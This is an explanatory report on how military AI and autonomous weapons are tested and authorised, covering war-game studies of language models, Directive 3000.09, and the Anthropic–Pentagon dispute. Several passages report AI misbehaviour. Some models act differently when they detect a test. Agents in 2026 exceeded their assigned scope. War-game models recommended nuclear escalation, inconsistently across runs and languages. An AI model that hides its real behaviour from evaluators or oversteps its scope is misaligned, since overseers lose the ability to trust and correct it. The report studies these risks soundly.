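The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, and developers can easily miss that they are not. A drone that films 30 vehicles for 100 frames each produces 3,000 images. If the network labels all of them correctly, the developers may claim a failure rate below 0.1 per cent. But the frames of one vehicle differ very little, so the test is closer to 30 trials than to 3,000, and the upper limit on the failure rate is closer to 9.5 per cent. A million simulated encounters have the same problem if they all depend on one faulty model of how a camera works.

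The conditions matter even more. If a share w₁ of the trials takes place in one condition, a share w₂ in another, and so on, and the system's failure rates in those conditions are p₁, p₂ and so on, then the test measures

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

Testers choose how many trials to run in each condition, but in the field the enemy can influence how often each condition occurs. Suppose a system passes all 299 of its trials, 290 in daylight and nine at dusk. At 95 per cent confidence, the upper limit on its overall failure rate is below 1 per cent, but the nine dusk trials alone leave an upper limit of 28 per cent at dusk. If enemy crews discover that the weapon performs poorly at dusk, they will move then, and the share of engagements at dusk will rise from the test's 3 per cent towards 100. The failure rate may then be many times what the test seemed to show, even though the system has not changed.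 For a condition with no trials, such as vehicles under a new kind of netting, the test sets no upper limit on the failure rate.

Sofia and colleagues argue that many civilian testing methods are sound but that developers still need to prove them under adversarial conditions, where an enemy jams the radio links and tries to deceive the sensors. A useful step is to hire a red team, a group of people who play the enemy and are rewarded for making the system fail. The failures they find show engineers where the system is weak, but engineers cannot use them to estimate how often the system will fail, because the team looks for the worst cases instead of sampling typical ones. A red team also cannot prove that it has found every failure.

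An armed force can instead restrict the weapon to the conditions in which it was tested. Statistical estimates from those tests are then defensible again, provided that someone can tell when the conditions no longer hold. Larwood and colleagues suggest a warning when the system nears the limits of its operating conditions, or a safety margin around them. They concede that those limits could be hard to detect and that how to check whether the conditions have been properly defined is an open research question. Use in combat provides more data, but from a mix of conditions that no tester planned.

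### Capability is not reliability

An AI system that can do something difficult may not do easier things dependably, though people who watch it succeed tend to assume that it will. Measurements of frontier models show how large the gap can be between what a model can sometimes do and what it can do dependably. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, gives them tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people need for the same tasks. It then fits a curve to each model's results. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which the curve gives it an even chance of success. Its 80 per cent horizon is the length at which the curve gives it a four in five chance.

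In November 2025, METR estimated a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, and an 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes. By that estimate, the model failed about one in five tasks that take a person roughly half an hour. A buyer who heard only the longer figure might wrongly expect it to handle an hour's work with ease.

The shape of METR's curve makes it possible to estimate how the gap widens at stricter standards. If h is the 50 per cent horizon, t the length of a task and k a number that sets the steepness of the curve, then

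odds of success = (h/t)ᵏ

At 27 minutes the odds of success are 4 to 1, so k is about 0.58. Success in 99 cases out of 100 means odds of 99 to 1, which the model reaches on this curve only for tasks that take a person about seven seconds. That figure is a rough extrapolation, because the curve is based on much longer tasks and the model may do better on very short ones. Still, the calculation shows why a horizon of several hours is not evidence of the failure rate of 1 per cent or less that a lethal mission might require.

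Models have improved quickly since then. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR put the 50 per cent horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current tasks cannot measure longer horizons reliably. The UK AI Security Institute calculated in May 2026 that the 80 per cent horizon was doubling about every four months. But neither horizon was measured on military work, and a programmer can rerun code that fails but a commander cannot redo a strike that has gone wrong.

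### Agents that change between trials

Inferring reliability from the number of trials without a failure is even harder for AI agents built on frontier models. Such an agent receives a goal, works out the steps, uses other software to carry them out, and may keep a memory of what it has done. In June 2026 the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, launched Agent Network, whose agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. The department promised rigorous testing. Richard and colleagues examined what testing could establish about such systems in command and control, which involves directing forces and adjusting their orders as a situation changes.

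Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that they rest on eight assumptions, all of which are less reliable for AI agents. One assumption is that repeated trials are independent. An agent with a memory carries information from one trial to the next, so its two-hundredth trial is not a repeat of its first. Another is that test results stay valid until somebody changes the system. The researchers imagine an agent that maintains a picture of shipping at sea and hands it from one watch officer to the next. Over time, the agent's guesses mix with the original observations, and the new officer cannot tell them apart. The agent's version number has not changed, so nothing prompts a new test.

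Other assumptions fail because an agent acts in a series of steps. In one of their scenarios, an agent proposes two transfers of military units. The first moves a maintenance unit between support areas. The second removes the unit protecting the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A tester who sorts outputs by type would put both under "unit transfers" and might check only the harmless one. An agent may also reorder a commander's priorities because of new intelligence or because it has misunderstood her intent, and the resulting orders can look identical in either case.

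Richard and colleagues divide the case for any system into a claim about what it will do, evidence from tests, and an argument that connects the two. In their view, the argument is the part that AI agents undermine. A developer can make a precise claim and run thousands of trials honestly, yet still have no good reason to think the fielded agent will behave like the one tested.

The proposed remedy is for a developer to define a limited mission and show that the agent stays within it, rather than claim that the agent is safe for command and control. Testers would judge the whole sequence of steps, because an agent can take a forbidden action on the way to a good final plan. Software would enforce certain limits while the agent is running, so that they do not depend on the agent's judgment. Testers would also measure how much the results vary when the agent repeats the same task, because one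 good plan is little evidence that the next will be good. In one scenario, two headquarters give a planning agent the same problem and get different plans, although neither headquarters has made a mistake.

Some testing would continue after the agent enters service, and the decision to field it would never be final. The force would introduce the agent in stages, watch for changes in its behaviour and in the goals it appears to pursue, and periodically remeasure its normal performance. Test evidence would have an expiry date, and a named owner would be responsible for any remaining uncertainty.

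These proposals fit the problem well, but much of what they require does not exist yet. Richard and colleagues say the narrower claims depend on methods that still have to mature. They do not cover whether people can supervise such an agent, which would require experiments with human operators. On lethal missions, a force that discovers an agent's faults in service may do so through deaths the agent has caused. Staged introduction reduces this danger only if the early stages involve no attacks. The matter is pressing because in 2026 developers reported that some of their agents had exceeded their assigned scope.

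### Language models in war games

*WARBENCH* (2026) notes that evaluations of language models for military use rely mostly on measures of tactical success, and calls for tests of whether the models respect legal and ethical limits. War games test how readily a model recommends force. Most of the published war-game experiments concern nuclear crises, which are very different from a drone choosing between two vehicles, but they show how much a model's behaviour can depend on details of the test.

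*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment of this kind. In each run, eight imaginary nations, all played by copies of the same model, interacted for 14 turns. On each turn they chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, running each one ten times in each of three situations: a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack. They scored actions from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use.

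All five models escalated at first, and the average escalation score of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rose from 10.15 to 26.02 from a neutral start. In some games the score jumped by more than half in a single turn, and the researchers found no pattern that would let them predict the jumps. From a neutral start, GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama-2-Chat chose nuclear attack in about 0.2 per cent of their actions, while a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training chose it in about 7 per cent. That version once gave "We have it! Let's use it" as its explanation for a nuclear strike.

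The ordinary GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. However, ten games in one situation without a nuclear strike still allow up to a 26 per cent chance of one in the next game. The models are long out of date, and Rivera and colleagues offered the experiment as a proof of concept.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested three newer models in more depth: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The models played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. Both sides moved at the same time on each turn. A model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions were ranked in 30 steps, from surrender to full nuclear war. Occasionally the game replaced a model's choice with a more violent one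 to simulate an accident.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strike | Full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The percentages give the share of games in which each model reached a given level. In 95 per cent of the games, both sides used nuclear signalling, which includes alerts, posturing and demonstrations but not the use of a weapon. The figures for full nuclear war come from only three cases. Gemini chose it once. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lower but still extreme step, and the accident rule raised it to full nuclear war. No model ever chose any of the eight steps that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

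The most important result for testers is that GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when it faced a deadline. In the nine games with no stated time limit, it lost every time and used tactical nuclear weapons in only 17 per cent. In the twelve games with a deadline, it won 75 per cent and used tactical nuclear weapons every time. An evaluator who had run only the open-ended games would have judged it cautious, perhaps too cautious. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also involved different crises, so the design cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario. There were also few games. Even so, a change this large is a good reason to test a model under time pressure before anyone relies on it in a war.

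*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) dropped the long games to get a much larger sample. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model advised and adding sentences about the threat that country faced. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order, giving about 380,000 answers.

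The models chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of their answers on escalation, but they chose nuclear threats much more often. The combined share of answers with either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. The average was 31 per cent when the models advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, since real states have different nuclear doctrines.

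The models often gave different answers to the same prompt. All five answers matched for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and for 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would not know that asking again might produce the opposite advice. Consistency did not guarantee restraint, since Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

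The format was far simpler than real staff work, with one question, a fixed list of answers and no chance to ask for more information. Jensen and colleagues also collected no answers from people, so the results cannot show whether officers would have been more consistent or less warlike.

The language of a prompt can change what a model recommends. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear power whose opponent could not retaliate, with 30 runs for each combination of model, situation and language. When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 93 per cent of the English runs and 17 per cent of the Japanese ones. In another test, where the nuclear power was already winning, Touchent kept the prompt in English but told the model to reason in Japanese, and the launch rate fell from 93 to 37 per cent.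 Five other models recommended a launch in most runs in every language. Touchent had presented the task as a board game and told the models that their leaders expected them to win, so the launch rates are weak evidence of what the models would recommend in a real crisis. The differences between languages are harder to dismiss, and an alliance that tests a model in English should not assume that the results hold for a member that uses it in another language.

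Some models also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, so a model that shows restraint in a wargame may not do so in real use. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) concludes that no current method can verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. This is correct if verification means proof, but testers can still measure how often a particular version recommends force in the scenarios they have written. They can reject a model that does so too often or whose recommendations conflict from one run to the next.

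## How armed forces authorise autonomous weapons

After a weapon is tested, someone has to decide whether the results are good enough for it to enter service. The United States has published unusually detailed rules on who decides, in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. Some need approval from three senior officials before development and again before they enter service, while others go through the ordinary procedures for buying weapons.

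### Which weapons need senior approval

The directive treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if it is intended to attack only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a certain model. A homing missile that finds its target after launch can still be semi-autonomous if its crew follows procedures that make it likely that only the selected target will be in view when the missile starts searching. A weapon that can select targets itself is autonomous, even if an operator is watching and can stop it.

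Semi-autonomous weapons do not need senior approval. Autonomous weapons are also exempt if they defend a base or a crewed vehicle, ship or aircraft against a sudden or massed attack, an operator supervises them, and they fire only at materiel (equipment rather than people). Two smaller exemptions cover supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels against materiel, and weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel.

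| Planned use | Senior approval? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An operator picks one tank and the weapon homes in on it | No | The operator selected the target |
| An operator picks a particular column of tanks | No | The column is a specific target group |
| The weapon searches an area for any tank of a certain model | Yes | A model is not a specific target group |
| A supervised gun defends a staffed base against a swarm of drones | No | Supervised defence against materiel |
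| The same gun defends the base with nobody able to intervene | Yes | No supervision |
| A supervised gun selects and fires at soldiers attacking the base | Yes | The targets are people |

These categories depend on how the force intends to use a weapon, so the same munition may be exempt for one use and need approval for another. Officials must record the reason for an exemption before formal development and again before fielding. Combatant commanders, who lead US forces in a region or for a particular function, must make sure that nobody uses an exempt weapon in a way that would need approval. Training and procedure may be all that prevents such use. The boundaries are also disputed. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues that the definitions need an update because people cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

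The directive covers only weapon systems, so a program that ranks targets for staff officers and is not part of a weapon seems to need no approval under it. The program's errors may also fall outside the directive's main measure of failure, the "unintended engagement", which is an attack on people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. If the program's output leads a commander to believe that a school is an enemy headquarters and she orders a strike on it, the strike is wrongful but arguably not unintended, because the weapon hits the building she intended to hit.

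### What the officials must verify

The Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon before formal development. Fielding requires a second approval from the same officials, except that the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. A working group that includes lawyers, testers and AI specialists supports them.

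In the first review, the three officials verify that the weapon's design will let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapon must complete its attacks within a time and an area that match the commanders' and operators' intentions. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator for further input. The design and the planned use must take account of the risk to people and objects that are not targets. The officials also check the measures against failure and tampering, the test plans, the plans for following the department's ethical principles for AI, and a preliminary legal review.

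To pass the second review, a weapon must have been tested for reliability under realistic conditions, including possible enemy attempts to defeat it. The tests must also have shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unwanted behaviour. Operators need training that explains what the weapon can and cannot do, and controls that show its status and let them switch functions off. Someone must be monitoring for changes in the surroundings, the data or the way troops use the weapon. A full legal review must be complete.

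The directive does not set a maximum failure rate. It requires tests to a "sufficient standard", given the harm that an unintended engagement could do, and has the research official oversee the creation of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. Simpson and Müller's standard is stricter, because it requires the risk to civilians to be as low as technology allows. A single limit would not suit every weapon, because an error rate that is tolerable against warships on the open sea could be intolerable in a town. But without one, the officials can approve a weapon without publishing the error rate they accepted.

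In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review. The directive does not define urgency or put a time limit on a waiver. As worded, a waiver removes only the review and its checklist. The duties to test the weapon and examine its legality appear in other parts of the directive, so they would still apply, but the three officials would not have to check the test results before troops used the weapon.

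### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" means

The directive's glossary does not define this phrase, but the Congressional Research Service explains that it means broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, rather than manual control of the weapon. The phrase does not require a human to authorise each attack or to supervise the weapon as it operates, since the directive allows officials to approve weapons that select and attack targets without further action by an operator.

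Suppose a commander knows that a valley contains only enemy armour, and she sends a munition there to attack tanks unsupervised for 20 minutes. She exercises judgment by choosing the place, the time and the type of target. The same order might not be appropriate if refugees were using a road through the valley, because she could not foresee which vehicles the munition would meet. With an opaque weapon, she would also have to judge how closely the valley resembled the test sites. A flexible standard lets the amount of supervision vary with the danger. It also makes violations hard to prove, because an official who approved the weapon for the valley with refugees could say that he considered the level of judgment appropriate.

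### The legal review

Weapons also go through a separate legal review, even if they are exempt from approval by the three officials. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, requires states to determine whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the treaty but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. Under Directive 3000.09, military departments must arrange a review when they intend to buy or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

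Lawyers traditionally ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering by its nature, and whether it is inherently indiscriminate, meaning that troops cannot direct it at a specific military target. They can answer these questions for a rifle from its design and ammunition, because the soldier who fires it chooses the target. An autonomous munition makes part of that choice itself, so lawyers also need test data on how well it distinguishes tanks from tractors, and in what conditions.

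A weapon can pass this review and still be unsuitable for a particular mission. A munition that attacks a civilian vehicle in one engagement out of a hundred is probably not inherently indiscriminate, but a commander who sends it into a crowded town may still violate the law. Lawyers can reduce this danger by approving the weapon only for certain targets and places, but how well these restrictions work depends on the quality of the tests used to set them.

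### A munition with learned target recognition

In a hypothetical case, the US Army wants a small drone that a soldier launches from a tube. It will search a square six kilometres on each side for up to 40 minutes and dive at any armoured vehicle it finds. A neural network trained on half a million labelled images will classify vehicles as armoured or not.

If a soldier had to mark each vehicle on a video feed, the drone would be semi-autonomous and exempt from senior approval. But the army expects the enemy to jam the radio link, so it also wants a mode in which the drone chooses its own targets. "Armoured vehicles" are a type of target rather than a specific group, so the drone needs senior approval in that mode. The marking mode does not exempt the drone, because the requirement covers weapons that have both modes.

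Some parts of the first review are fairly easy. Conventional code, which testers can read, can end the search after 40 minutes and prevent attacks outside the square. Jamming might still make the drone miscalculate its position. The commander exercises judgment by choosing the square, the time and the type of vehicle.

It is much harder to show that the design accounts for the risk to other vehicles. Under the directive, the officials should consider a weapon's "target selection and engagement logic", among other things. Programmers could hand over this logic if they had written it as code, but nobody can read it from the weights of the drone's network. The army could add written rules, such as a ban on attacks within 200 metres of a known hospital or when the network's confidence is below 95 per cent. These rules would help, but the network could still mistake a tractor for a tank with 99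 per cent confidence.

The directive also requires appropriate technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". The developers can let auditors inspect the training images and can describe how they trained the network, but they cannot explain a particular output. On a lenient reading, this is enough, because the requirement covers technologies and data sources rather than individual outputs. A strict reading would exclude nearly every weapon that relies on a large neural network, and nothing in the directive suggests such a ban.

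Suppose the drone makes two wrongful attacks in 400 trials, both on tractors towing long pipes. The officials know how often it failed, but neither they nor the engineers know whether the network reacted to the pipes, the shadows or something else. The engineers add 3,000 pictures of tractors and retrain the network overnight. This shows that they can change the drone quickly, as the directive requires. But the army must also test the new version to make sure it has not lost any critical safety features. Repeating the 400 trials will take weeks, and a force at war will be tempted to field the new version before doing so.

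One of the directive's rules on retesting fits conventional software better than neural networks. Testers have to examine each new or revised "operating state", and a change in how the system moves between states may require a full new test. The retrained drone may no longer recognise certain civilian vehicles, but it still has the same states, such as searching, tracking and attacking. The general duty to test software changes still applies, but testers might miss the problem if they relied on this rule alone.

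After the officials approve the drone for desert use, another unit wants it for farmland, where enemy crews have begun to cover their tanks with netting. A new senior review is necessary if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. The move to farmland probably meets this test. It is harder to tell whether the retrained network does, because comparing the old and new weights would not show how much the drone's behaviour has changed. The army has to run new tests to find that out, and those tests are much of the work of a review.

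### The order to rewrite the directive

In April 2026 the US military approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine, which sets out how the armed forces decide what to attack. The document is unclassified but not public. Bloomberg's reporters read it, and NDTV carried their report under the title *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating each action, and foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says the speed of future wars and enemies' advances in AI may require completely autonomous systems.

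The doctrine acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. It also contains new material on reducing civilian harm. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That would be stricter than Directive 3000.09 requires, but the official was describing present practice, while the chapter concerns the future. Neither the chapter nor the official's statement authorises any particular weapon.

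President Trump ordered a revision of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War until 3 September to issue it and required a review every year after that. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also requires the AI that national security agencies adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

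The definitions of these words suggest what a new directive might emphasise. Reliability has its usual meaning. Robustness means maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended operating conditions. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, and controllability is the ability to monitor and correct a system. An opaque weapon could meet all four requirements without anyone being able to explain its outputs. The robustness requirement is in one respect tougher than a reliability test, because it covers conditions the system was not designed for, but the memorandum sets no minimum level of performance for those conditions.

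Another provision is meant to prevent companies from significantly changing a system without the government's knowledge and approval. This would help keep test evidence valid, since an unannounced update could leave troops with a different version from the one officials approved. The timetable was less helpful, because agencies had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI, a month longer than the department had to rewrite the directive that relies on such tests.

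No revised directive appears to have become public by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. It is unclear whether the department has issued one and, if so, whether it kept the senior review, the exemptions or the waiver. The memorandum also required a classified annex, so some of the rules may remain secret even if the department publishes a new directive.

### Objections and a bill in Congress

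A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego warned Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth in a letter that weaker safeguards and rushed reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths (Senator Gallego's office, 2026). He also worried that enemies might manipulate hastily fielded weapons to cause such incidents, because an ally whose citizens had died might refuse to let US forces use its bases or airspace.

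Gallego asked how a new directive would prevent friendly fire, including attacks that follow recommendations from decision-support systems. He also asked whether the department had told allies about autonomous weapons on their territory, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff assigned to analyse civilian harm. He requested answers by 26 June. The department had not yet written the revision, so Gallego could not show that it would weaken the safeguards, but a 90-day deadline left little time to study the risks he listed.

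Directive 3000.09 is a departmental policy, so the executive branch can change it without a vote in Congress. On 8 June, Senator Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, which would put similar rules into law. The Senate referred the bill to its Armed Services Committee. As introduced, it would require senior approval for a wider range of weapons than the directive does, including many semi-autonomous ones that use AI to recommend or prioritise targets, with some exceptions.

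The bill would make a designated commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, however much AI contributed to it. Weapons would have to record the data behind each target selection, the "decision logic" and the operator's actions. For a neural network, the record could include the images it received and the scores it produced, but not the reasons for those scores. An uncrewed weapon that lost its radio link could attack only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. The army wanted the autonomous mode so that the invented drone could choose its own targets under jamming, which this rule would prevent.

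### What the Government Accountability Office found

A report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, offers some evidence of how the department applies its rules on AI. *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026 at the request of a Senate committee, examined the department's "Responsible AI" programme, which is meant to make AI systems trustworthy and speed up their adoption. The programme is based on ethical principles from 2020 and six tenets from 2021, which cover matters such as oversight and monitoring.

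GAO surveyed officials in ten parts of the department, each about one selected AI project. Some of the systems recognise targets, while others process surveillance data or support tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), an NPR story, reports the results. Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. Four said the project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Most of the projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets.

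GAO's ten cases were not a random sample, and they are few compared with the 378 uses of AI that the department reported in February 2026. Even in a random sample, three out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The officials were describing their own projects, some at an early stage, and a team that reports a risk may have looked harder for one. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, also pointed out that the tenets come from a memo and are not binding in the way a department instruction is. The survey does not show how many autonomous weapons senior officials have reviewed or how well they did so.

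Before an AI weapon enters service, the three officials must verify that it will be consistent with the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports GAO's finding that 29 of the plan's 64 tasks remained incomplete in April 2026. The division in charge had filled only three of its ten posts by February, and officials said they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The three officials may therefore have to check weapons against a plan that the department has not finished carrying out, with little help from the division responsible for it.

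GAO recommended that the Pentagon give its Responsible AI Council a charter and act on staffing. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that the department agreed with both recommendations, but according to KJZZ it had carried out neither by 22 October. Hegseth had said in January that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment".

### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

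While the revision of the directive was pending, Hegseth reorganised the offices that buy autonomous weapons. Williams (2026), in *Under new management*, reported in July that Hegseth had ordered the creation of a portfolio manager for uncrewed systems who would report directly to senior leaders. On 30 September Hegseth announced Project Agincourt, which is to turn this work into a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a plan to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and reach an initial capability by 1 October 2027.

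The command does not exist yet. Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) explains that the president can create it under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days, but that the powers Hegseth wants over budgets and purchasing may need new legislation. The project's leaders have written that if Congress does not act, the secretary can delegate the powers he already has.

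They approach evidence differently from the 2023 directive. In a letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, they promise that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will decide which systems the department expands and which it cuts. Troops would get a say early, and the department would be less likely to keep a weapon that looked good only on paper. But a competition could favour indiscriminate weapons unless the judges count wrongful engagements separately. Combat can also provide evidence only once a weapon is in use, whereas the senior review is meant to come first.

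The department is also trying to speed up approval of particular kinds of weapon. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth issued new guidance in November on buying and fielding weapons against drones. Many such weapons would not need senior approval under the 2023 directive if an operator supervised them and they defended a staffed base. The ordinary buying process is the main check on these weapons, and speeding it up could leave less time for testing.

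### What Britain and China have published

Unlike the United States, Britain and China have joined Additional Protocol I, a treaty that requires them to review new weapons but not to publish the results.

The British Ministry of Defence's policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean real-time supervision or control through limits set beforehand, so the British standard is about as flexible as the American one. The British principles are more explicit about understanding, since they require the relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of both an AI system and its outputs. This requirement would be harder to meet with an opaque network than the American one on technologies and data sources, although "appropriate" again leaves room for argument.

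Joint Service Publication 936, which the ministry issued in 2024, turns these principles into internal rules. It applies to AI throughout British defence, so unlike Directive 3000.09, it covers programs that recommend targets but are not part of a weapon.

In a 2022 paper for the United Nations talks in Geneva, China listed five characteristics of an unacceptable autonomous weapon: it is lethal, operates without human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once it has started, kills indiscriminately, and learns by itself in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five to count as unacceptable, hardly any real weapon would, and an opaque network whose weights stay fixed after training would not have the fifth. According to the paper, acceptable weapons always remain under human control, and people can suspend them at any time.

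The invented drone is neither acceptable nor unacceptable under China's definitions. Nobody can suspend it once the enemy jams its radio, so it does not qualify as acceptable. But it attacks only what it takes to be armoured vehicles and does not learn during the mission, which keeps it out of the unacceptable category. China does not appear to have published a procedure like the American one, so outsiders cannot tell who in its armed forces would decide such a case or what test results they would need to see.

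## Limits set by AI companies and by international negotiation

An armed force that has approved an AI system may still be unable to send it on a particular mission, because the company that supplies the system can forbid that use in its contract and states can agree to ban it by treaty. In 2026 the US government and the AI company Anthropic were in a contract dispute, while diplomats in Geneva argued over the text of a possible treaty.

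### The two uses Anthropic excluded

The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises Anthropic's account of how its dispute with the Pentagon began. The Pentagon started using the company's Claude models in March 2025 under a usage policy for government customers. That September it insisted that the models be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

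Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended both exceptions on 26 February 2026 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He objected to mass surveillance mainly on principle. The government can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant. AI could assemble these records into a picture of anyone's life, and a more accurate model would make this worse.

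He opposed fully autonomous weapons, which have no human in the loop, mostly because of the current performance of AI. He wrote that such weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough" to power them today. He added that the weapons lacked proper oversight, without which they could not be relied on to show the judgment of trained troops. Anthropic had offered to work with the department on reliability, but the department had not accepted.

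Amodei gave no failure rate and described no tests, so outsiders cannot check his claim directly. The published evidence is consistent with his claim. In Touchent's war games, for example, a Claude model's advice changed greatly depending on the language of the prompt. But those games cannot show how often Claude would mistake a tractor for a tank.

### The demand for all lawful uses

On the same day, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied that the department wanted autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", as NOTUS's *Anthropic Rejects the Pentagon's Demand That It Remove AI Safeguards* reports. He asked Anthropic to allow the use of Claude "for all lawful purposes" and wrote that no company would dictate the terms on which the department makes operational decisions.

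Amodei knew of no case in which the two exceptions had slowed the military's adoption of Claude. Neither man named a current mission that the exceptions prevented, so the public argument was about who should set limits on future ones. The two men may also have meant different things by human involvement. Under US policy, a person can be involved by choosing the area, time and type of target before launch. Anthropic's exception would still rule out using Claude for a weapon that then picked its own targets.

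According to Amodei, the department had said it would contract only with AI companies that accepted "any lawful use" and removed their safeguards in both areas. A developer that signs on those terms leaves the limits to the law and the department. For autonomous weapons those limits are loose, because the law of war does not ban such weapons as a class and the executive branch can rewrite Directive 3000.09. Even if the developer believes its model is too unreliable to control a weapon, it has no contractual right to prevent that use.

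### The supply-chain designation and the lawsuits

On 27 February Hegseth announced that the department would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that the US had historically reserved this label for its adversaries, and promised to sue. Amodei had already pointed out that threatening this designation contradicted the department's threat to use the Defense Production Act to force the removal of the safeguards, which implied that Claude was essential to national security.

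President Trump and Hegseth went further than cancelling a contract. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) recounts that they told all federal agencies to permanently stop using Anthropic's products. They also barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

The department relied on two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in separate courts. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the laws define a supply-chain risk differently.

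| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
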